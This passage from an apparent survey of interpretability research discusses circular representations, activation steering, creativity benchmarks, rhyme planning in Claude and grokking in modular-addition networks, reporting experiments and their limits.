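Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between days on a curve through the seven days mean anything. Using the same Llama model, they found that the smooth results depend on which layer is edited. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a gradual change there turns almost directly into a gradual change in the answer. When they moved the vector at layer 2 instead, the output stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly in between.

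They then looked for something the gaps might represent. One candidate was the time of day, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Mentioning a time shifted the vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction associated with early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

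Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the vectors towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, so they did not fill the gaps either.

This is a problem for the idea that networks find new concepts in the spaces between familiar ones, because the spaces between weekdays seem to be empty. But weekdays may be an unusually bad test of that idea, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a model to learn. A car's position varies continuously, and intermediate points did produce sensible images.

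According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), edits also show that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, rather than with the circle of months. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then has to turn 14 into February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this surprising, because moving six places round a circle of twelve would give February directly.

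The addition involves circles other than the circle of months. On a circle that repeats every 5 numbers, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and the model needs a circle that repeats every 20 to tell them apart. So an edit near the output along the circle of months can change the answer even though the model didn't use that circle to compute the sum.

### Counting characters in Claude

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) followed the geometry through most of a calculation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, continues text with a fixed line width. Haiku receives tokens without any indication of their length in characters. To break lines in the right places, it has to add up the token lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In one example, a line can hold 50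 characters and already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line.

The vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Several attention heads (units that each compare tokens independently) each contribute a nearly straight piece, and these pieces add up to the curve. When the team deleted the six dimensions, Haiku's predictions got much worse only where a line break should come next. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

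To find out how much room is left, the model rotates one curve onto another. In a simplified version, a count of i characters lies at an angle of i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k characters lies at k degrees. Their dot product is cos(k − i), which is highest when the line is full. If an attention head first rotates the counts by 5 degrees, the dot product becomes

cos(k − i − 5)

which is highest when five characters remain. The same rotation works for lines of 40 or 140 characters, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each width. This would be impossible if the model stored each count as a single number. Multiplying a count by a width only gives bigger results for bigger numbers, with no peak near the end of the line.

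Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. The output of a single head is sometimes ambiguous about how much room is left (for example, it is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters), so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different rotations.

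Finally, Haiku has to combine the room left, r, with the length of the next word, w. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions. Ignoring some curvature, adding (r, 0) and (0, w) gives (r, w). The word fits if r is at least w, so the straight line r = w separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a flat boundary of this kind scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

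The team also used their account to cause a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in code diffs they also attend to the symbol "@@". When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that caused serious disruption were related to code or separators.

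This is a strong result by the standards of the field. The account predicts errors as well as successes, edits confirm its main steps, and the rotation explains why one mechanism works for many widths. But the new outputs are only correct line breaks in unfamiliar text. Haiku had probably seen most common line widths in training, and the study doesn't show whether the rotation would work for a width it hadn't seen.

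### Drawing out a combination that was never trained

Researchers need to control the training data to test novelty properly. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with a small diffusion model that drew coloured circles. They trained it on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles. The training data contained no small blue circles, so a correct output would also be novel.

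Early in training, the model responded with something close to one of the three familiar kinds. In some of the five training runs, it began to draw small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, but in the others it never did. From about 6,000 steps, however, the team could get small blue circles in every run by editing the vector that carried the request, adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue". Before that, the edits didn't work.

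The model could therefore combine size and colour some time before ordinary requests could bring this ability out. In a further test, the team put the part of the finished model that processes requests into copies saved earlier in training. These copies could draw small blue circles from about the point in training at which the edits had begun to work. Later training seems mainly to have connected requests to an ability the model already had.

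The team found a similar gap with photographs of faces. They withheld pictures of women wearing hats from training. Ordinary requests did not reliably produce such pictures within 2 million training steps, but edits could.

The experiment partly passes the contrast test, because it shows the same model changing from near-copies to a new combination. It doesn't show what changed in the geometry. The team saw a sharp turn at the right moment in what they call "concept space", but that is a plot of how often the images had the right size and colour, so it describes the model's outputs rather than its activation vectors. The task was also very simple, with one missing combination out of four.

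Later work on steering has mostly focused on control, although some researchers have looked for directions that make a language model's writing more original. An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues comes closer to testing novelty. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring squares. This arrangement doesn't appear in ordinary text, so the model had to infer it from the list.

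The vectors for the words formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along the sheet in one direction shifted the model's predictions across the grid but hardly up or down. This suggests that a model can build a usable geometry for a situation that wasn't in its training data, which the experiments with weekdays could not show. But the list had already covered the grid, so steering only reached positions that the model had already been given.

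### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the expected output by activating a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a hidden pathway. If an edit produced a new picture through a hidden pathway, it would not show how the network produces new pictures without edits.

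Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network turns its input x into the vector (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals x. The first number copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could have a large effect but is always zero, and only the third does any work.

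Running the network with x = 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it with x = 3 gives (3, 0, 3). We then copy information from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0). The two vectors differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1, 0). Adding that part to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct for x = 3. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the input to the output, even though the network never uses it that way. The edit used the difference in the first number to change the second from 0 to 1.

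Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a network this simple, rotating the coordinates would make the diagonal the genuine route. They argue that this defence is much weaker in a real language model, where the rotation would have to mix different components. Their main test used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model keeps track of the order of the names.

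The team searched for a direction that would reverse this information in a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant. Edits along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But replacing the block's entire activation vector slightly increased the preference, which is odd if the block carries the information. When the team removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the edits removed only 13.5% of the preference. The same change weakened edits along a direction in the model's main stream of computation much less, from 140.7% to 127.5% (anything over 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name).

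Other researchers have disputed how often such illusions occur in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to create cases where the right answer is known. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behaved as before. After 1.4 million edits, they could check which successful edits depended on a planted pathway by switching the pathways off.

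In a task about choosing "he" or "she", standard measures of how far a vector is from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying those edits, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance. So even if manifold steering keeps a vector close to natural ones, the edit may not work through the network's usual mechanism.

Liu and Chen had more success by examining activity after the edit. They reran the model with the edit but kept each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output. If the edit's effect disappears, that effect depended on unnatural activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A version that also checks combinations helped in some models but not in others.

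In the original models, which had no planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B it flagged about 30% in one grammar task, though only for edits that Liu and Chen had kept away from the most natural directions. An automated search for effective directions seems especially likely to find hidden pathways. In GPT-2, nearly all the successes of an unrestricted search relied on planted pathways, but the share fell to under 5% when the search penalised unnatural activity in later layers.

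Another safeguard is to look for an input that has the same effect as the edit. Park and colleagues did this with their circles by exaggerating the colour in the request instead of editing a vector. For example, they changed the amounts of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Small blue circles appeared at about the same point in training as they had with the edits, which makes it much less likely that the edits worked only through a mechanism that no input could trigger.

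## Experiments on originality in language models

Editing an activation vector can move a simulated car up a hill or change a model's output from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and both results are easy to check. Some researchers have used similar edits to make language models more original, which is much harder to check. Their conclusions therefore depend on how accurately they score originality.

### Scoring an idea

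In the Alternative Uses Test, people or models list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, and raters judge how original, surprising and useful each idea is. The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. The participant names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(v, w))

Here v and w are the GloVe vectors of two words, and the average covers all 21 pairs. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the score would be 80. People average about 78 in the reference sample of 9,297 that *CreativityNeuro* uses (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026).

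A model can do well on this test by repeating itself. When Schapiro's team gave the test to six language models, an average of about a quarter of each model's answers came from its own ten most frequent words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. A list of such words scores well no matter how often a model repeats it.

Story tests have other gaps. In the Creative Short Story test, a model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes up to five sentences around them while avoiding the obvious plot. Its "surprise" score is the average distance between the vectors of consecutive sentences. Earlier research found that this score agrees well with expert judgements, but a story that changed the subject in every sentence would also score well. Another benchmark, CS4, uses the language model GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 can process the whole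 story but may give long or polished ones higher scores. To limit that problem, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, put all answers into a standard form before people and a model judge scored them. They define creativity as the average of novelty and usefulness, so a completely useless idea can still get half the maximum score.

None of these scores measures whether an idea was in the training data. If a model suggests grinding a brick into pigment, a rater who has never heard of this will find it original, even if the training data included a craft website that describes it. Checking would require searching an enormous collection of text for the same idea in any wording. A higher score may therefore only mean that the model has reproduced a more obscure idea.

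### Novelty and usefulness in an invented world

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing everything the model learns about. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, did this with a web of concepts joined by labelled links. They trained small language models on the individual links, then asked for a path from one concept to another that used certain labels and avoided others. They scored each path by

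novelty = a × (number of links) + b × (average of −log w)

usefulness = (1 + c × number of required labels) × (1 + d × number of forbidden labels)

where w is how common a link's label is, and a, b, c and d are constants. A path that breaks any of the rules has a usefulness of zero. Creativity is novelty times usefulness, averaged over many requests.

With all four constants set to 1, a path of three links whose labels each have a frequency of one in ten has a novelty of 3 + 2.3 = 5.3. If the request included one required and one forbidden label, the path's usefulness is 4 and its creativity is 21.2. If the path uses the forbidden label, its creativity is zero, however novel it is.

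The team trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights and varied their shape. For a given number of weights and amount of computing, a model can have many layers with short vectors or few layers with long ones. At 100 million weights, creativity peaked at around eight layers. At all three sizes, the best ratio of vector length to number of layers was between 200 and 300. The team suspect that models with few layers have too few steps to connect distant concepts, and that those with short vectors have too little room to represent them. This explanation is a guess, because the study measured only the models' outputs and not what happens inside them.

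Novelty fell as the number of required and forbidden labels grew, even in the larger models. Schapiro and colleagues say this trade-off casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of current language models. That seems far too strong, since their largest model is tiny by current standards. Some of the decline may also come from the task, because each extra rule removes some of the available paths. Comparing each answer with the most novel path still allowed would help to separate this effect from the models' own limitations.

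Their novelty score rewards long paths and rare labels, and it doesn't measure whether an output appeared in the training data either. Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier designed simpler tasks in which researchers can look up whether an exact combination occurred in training. This comes closer to testing whether an output is novel, but it doesn't distinguish trivial new combinations from remarkable ones.

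### A creativity direction and its cost in accuracy

When the small models failed at this task, they mostly invented concepts or links that didn't exist, which people would call hallucination in a chatbot. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad et al., 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that help it write creatively also make it get facts wrong.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, treating each attention head as a separate component and splitting each layer's block of neurons into quarters. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average over many texts, so its contribution no longer depended on what the model was reading. They removed one component at a time, had the model write stories, and ranked the components by how far the scores on Creative Short Story and CS4 fell. The ten components with the highest combined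 rank in each model became its "creativity-critical" set.

Next, they removed these components while the models answered 2,000 trivia questions and 2,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Several of the removals raised accuracy on both sets, and by clearly more than removing 200 random components did. The paper gives examples for four components in Llama and five in Qwen, a mix of attention heads and groups of neurons, all in layers 10 to 17. Without one group of neurons in layer 13, Qwen correctly placed the 2006 football World Cup in Germany instead of Italy, which won it.

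This is the most convincing part of the study. Damaging a model usually makes it less accurate, so damage is unlikely to explain an improvement. Removing the components also barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. But not every component in the top ten passed the comparison with random removals, and some of the gain may come from formatting, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. For example, one correction changed Qwen's answer to a question about a decade from "1645" to "1640s".

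Glazer and colleagues also looked for directions for creativity and hallucination. To find the creativity direction, they asked for two stories about each of 50 sets of three words, one unconventional and one straightforward. As in ordinary steering, the direction ran from the average for the straightforward stories to the average for the unconventional ones. The hallucination direction ran from correct trivia answers to wrong ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42 and 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart.

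As a control, the team computed a direction separating positive from negative sentiment in film reviews. In Llama it was nearly at right angles to the other two directions, with cosines of −0.07 and −0.13. In Qwen it pointed partly away from both, with cosines of −0.46 and −0.39. Something more general than creativity may be involved in Qwen, possibly uncertainty, since a model may spread probability over many continuations both when it writes an unusual story and when it lacks the information to answer a question.

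The creativity direction is also more effective at reducing surprise in stories than at increasing it. The strongest steering towards creativity raised the surprise score only from 0.051 to 0.057 in one model and from 0.079 to 0.083 in the other, while trivia accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.0% and from 45.0% to 33.8%. Slightly weaker steering left the surprise score below its starting value in both models. Steering away from creativity lowered surprise to 0.039 and 0.058 and raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0%. Steering towards creativity had mixed results on other tests. Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Test rose from 19.3 to 28.6, but its score on the Divergent Association Task hardly changed.

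The team tested two models of similar size and counted only wrong short answers as hallucinations. They showed that the two behaviours overlap in these models, but this doesn't establish their claim that the trade-off is structural, which would require showing that a model must give up one behaviour to have the other.

### Changing weights instead of activations

CreativityNeuro makes a permanent change to the model's weights, so nobody has to add a vector at each word. It starts from pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". For each weight W, it computes

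importance = Σ |W| × |x|

where x is the number that the weight multiplies, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the prompts. A weight of 0.5 that multiplies a 4 adds 2 to its importance. The method takes the most important weights for the creative prompts, drops those that are also among the most important for the plain prompts, and multiplies the rest by 1 + α. It needs no examples of creative writing and no further training. The importance score measures how much a weight contributes, though, and gives no information about what it contributes.

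Schapiro and colleagues tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On the Divergent Association Task, the edited models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, while the same models reached the 88th when given creative examples in the prompt. Activation steering also reached the 94th, but only when the team built the steering direction from answers they had already scored. The team tried dozens of settings for each model and kept the one that scored best on the same test, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

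Their experiment with human raters is stronger evidence. The 720 participants rated ideas without knowing which came from an edited model. In the Alternative Uses Test, the edit raised originality by 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43. In a second task, where models invented game-show challenges, it raised originality by 0.40. Activation steering did not reliably improve results on either task, although it had matched CreativityNeuro on the word lists. A direction that raises originality scores on one test may therefore not raise them on another. CreativityNeuro seems to carry over better, but one of its six prompt sets includes a request for unusual uses for a brick, so the Alternative Uses Test may not have been entirely new to every edited model.

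The edited models' ideas were also less useful. One highly rated suggestion was to hollow out a book, glue in strips of wood and play it as a giant marimba. Among the unedited models' ideas, the more original ones already tended to be less useful (correlation −0.49), so the edit may simply have traded more usefulness for originality. A measure that combined originality, surprise and usefulness was 15% higher for the edited models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

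Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, also fell by about 3 percentage points. To prevent this, the team tried excluding weights that were important for a sample of MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, yet accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points while the originality score rose slightly. The team concludes that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights. The results from Qwen and Llama fit that conclusion, but the team acknowledges that the importance score could also be at fault. Scaling an equally large random set of weights would show how much any edit of this size reduces accuracy.

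The effect also seems to be spread across several layers. On average, changing only the later half of the layers produced the full gain on the word lists, while the best single layers produced between 50% and 72% of it. If that holds for creativity more broadly, one direction at one layer can be only part of the cause.

### Randomness, style and judges

Many things can raise a creativity score without being the source of a model's ordinary ideas, so a higher score after adding a direction doesn't show that the direction is why the model is creative. Removing the direction is a better test, because the originality should disappear if the direction is its source. Glazer's team did something close to this when they removed components and pushed stories away from creativity, but they measured a drop in scores, which could have other causes.

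One possible explanation is randomness. Language models choose unlikely words more often when a setting called temperature is raised. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that higher temperatures went with slightly more novel and less coherent stories. Editing a model could also make its word choices more random. The results in CreativityNeuro count against this as a full explanation, because the edited models beat unedited ones at a range of temperatures and other sampling settings. In the Alternative Uses Test, activation steering also made answers more varied than CreativityNeuro did but didn't reliably make them more original, so the raters were evidently responding to more than variety.

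Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both teams began with prompts that ask for a certain writing style, so their edits might make a model sound whimsical without giving it better ideas. Before people rated the game-show challenges, another language model removed titles and self-praise but left the other wording unchanged, so a colourful description of an ordinary idea could still have been rated highly. Rewriting every answer in the same plain style, as Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tried to do, would make the comparison fairer.

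The choice of judge also affects which components count as creative. GPT-4's ratings made up half of the ranking in the study of Qwen and Llama, so some of the top ten components may contribute to whatever GPT-4 rates highly in a story. Human raters have preferences too, and neither kind of rating shows whether an idea came from the training data. A more convincing experiment would steer a model whose training text can be searched, look for each highly rated idea in that text, and compare the results with those from random edits that make the output equally varied.

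### How Claude wrote a line about a rabbit

Studies of rhyme examine how a model produced a particular line, without using originality scores. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente's team later reused. The first line ends in "grab it", and Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

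The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons that, much like a sparse autoencoder, represents their computation using 30 million features. They then traced how these features influenced one another. At the end of the first line, "it" activated features for similar sounds, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable, so a likely ending influenced the words leading up to it.

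The edits support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". Adding a "green" feature also changed the ending, but only at the line break. When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the target word 70% of the time. With "green" added, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense, so the model had found a reasonable way to reach a word it would not otherwise have chosen.

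This explanation does well on the contrast test, at least for a single line. It explains why the words before the rhyme lead up to it instead of being a random string or a stock phrase, and it doesn't require judging how creative the line is. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.

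In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen changed rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but those words did little to prepare for the new ending. When an unedited model continued from them, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Like Haiku, these models seem to choose an ending early, but they don't seem to build the line around it.

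*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Copying in all of the line break's activations from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. Jacopin thinks these results limit where the original finding applies but don't refute it, since the models were much smaller and the features were found by a different method.

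The plan may also be somewhere else. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model tested, but steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A small model could use that last word directly when it generates the rhyme, in which case steering at the line break would have no effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes find information about the coming rhyme at the line break mainly in larger models, though a probe alone can't show that a model uses that information.

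Rhyme may be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a search for similar planning features in code and cooking found none distinct enough to use. Rhyme probably differs because rhyming verse is common on the web, so models develop separate features for groups of rhyming words. A model might plan a program or a recipe just as far ahead, but in a form this method can't detect.

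## Small networks whose arithmetic has been worked out in full

Modular addition is easier to study than planning in poems because researchers can list every possible problem, unlike every line of verse a model might write. It adds two whole numbers below a fixed number p and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With p = 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. Researchers can train a small network on some of them, test it on all the others, and work out how it gets the unseen ones right.

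The task became popular because Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found, in *Grokking*, that a network can start to generalise long after it has fit its training data. They trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. One network, trained on half of the division table, got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised until about step 100,000, and took about a million steps to become nearly perfect on the unseen half. Power's team called this delayed improvement "grokking".

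The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training examples, even when these made up 95% of the table. When grokking does happen, it is useful for studying novelty because the same network changes from memorising to generalising while its training data stay the same.

### Parallelograms

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, started with ordinary addition and a very simple network. It looks up an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer:

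answer = Dec(E(a) + E(b))

Suppose the network has learned that 1 + 4 = 5, and its embeddings satisfy

E(1) + E(4) = E(2) + E(3)

The decoder then receives the same vector for 2 + 3 as for 1 + 4, so it must output 5 for both, even if 2 + 3 was not in the training data. The embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the corners of a parallelogram, or of a flattened one if they lie on a line. "Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form the same shape in the word analogies.

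Training can create this parallelogram from sums that have other answers. Since 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are both 2, and 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are both 4, the decoder has to give the same answer within each pair. If it never gives the same answer for two different vectors, the embeddings must satisfy

E(0) + E(2) = E(1) + E(1), so E(2) − E(1) = E(1) − E(0)

E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3), so E(4) − E(3) = E(1) − E(0)

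The two left-hand differences are therefore equal, and rearranging them gives E(1) + E(4) = E(2) + E(3). Once the network has learned that 1 + 4 = 5, it will also get 2 + 3 right. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to force the embeddings into even spacing. (The paper counts eight, but it lists 2 + 4 twice.)

Liu and colleagues tested this account by counting parallelograms. They used the numbers 0 to 9, which give 55 sums if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as one. After training a network on some of the sums, they looked for unseen sums that a parallelogram in the embeddings linked to a training sum, and predicted

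accuracy = (training sums + linked unseen sums) / 55

For example, 30 training sums and 15 linked ones would give 45/55, or 82%. The predictions matched the measured accuracy well for training sets of many sizes. The theory also predicts a threshold at about 40% of the data, or 22 sums. Below it, the training sums usually leave the position of at least one number undetermined. In the experiments, the embeddings became evenly spaced at about the same training-set size.

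The close match comes from a setting where each embedding was a single number and the researchers had built in the addition step. With longer embeddings the count can fail, because the numbers may be evenly spaced along one dimension and scattered along the others, which the decoder can learn to ignore. In a similar experiment with permutations, the prediction was only a lower limit on accuracy, so some of the generalisation must have come from something else.

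On creativity, Liu and colleagues assume that today's networks "can only copy what datasets (explicitly or implicitly) tell it to do", which they call a belief, not a strict argument. They use this assumption to calculate the highest accuracy a network could reach. It seems reasonable for addition, but "implicitly" covers a lot. The answer to 2 + 3 is implicit in five other sums, and a new theorem is implicit in its axioms, so copying in this sense could include some very original work.

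### Adding angles

Numbers wrap round in modular addition, so even spacing along a line doesn't suit it. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. A PCA map of its embeddings showed no structure at first, but the embeddings formed a circle when the network got all the unseen sums right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network uses its circles. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

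On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which makes 420 degrees. Taking away a full turn leaves 60 degrees, or 2. The network has coordinates instead of angles, with a number at angle x represented by (cos x, sin x), so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

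The number 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate, at angle z, the score

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The calculation is the same whether or not 9 + 5 was in the training data, which is why the network can answer unseen sums.

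With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. On circle k, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360k/113 degrees. Nanda and colleagues found k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so consecutive numbers are 45 degrees apart on the first circle and 166 degrees apart on the last. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers one above and one below it score about −2.

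The team tested this account by removing parts of the calculation and measuring the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, but removing everything except those five cut it by 70%. The five circles affect the output through ten directions in the space of neuron activations, one cosine and one sine for each circle. Without those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 random guessing would give.

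### From memorising to calculating

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could trace their role through the network's training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network learned its training sums without using these frequencies, so it was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the frequencies harmed its answers on the training sums more and more. The network was evidently replacing memorised answers with calculated ones, although its performance on unseen sums had barely changed. That performance improved suddenly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. Park and colleagues' image generator also had an ability before it could show it in response to ordinary requests.

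Nanda's team attribute the change to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The circular solution needs smaller weights than a memorised list, so weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of competition between the two solutions. They used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

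Weight decay can't be the only cause, because Power's division network grokked without it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) report a run with weight decay in which the same task took about 79,000 steps, and they present a training penalty that shortens the delay further. The delay may partly result from how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

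### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both have circular embeddings and still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two such networks, both of which got every sum modulo 59 right. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities, as the trigonometric identities for adding angles require. In the other, attention was fixed, so it could only add the two embeddings. They called the method of adding angles the "clock" and concluded that the second network used a different method, the "pizza".

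The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, this is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. Every pair whose answer is 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, so the network can find the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because

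|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values.

The method has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. More generally, each candidate's score is

|cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

so the scores are weaker the further apart the two numbers are. The second network showed this pattern. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Several circles together make up for the weak spots, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the second network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The first network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

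Later work suggests that the two methods are less different than they seemed. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons that use the same frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc of midpoints that the pizza method predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. Nanda's team did find the angle of the sum in their network, but in the neurons' outputs, so the neurons may compute it from the midpoint.

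McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both methods as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The networks combine approximate information instead of exact remainders. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the team's experiments support this.

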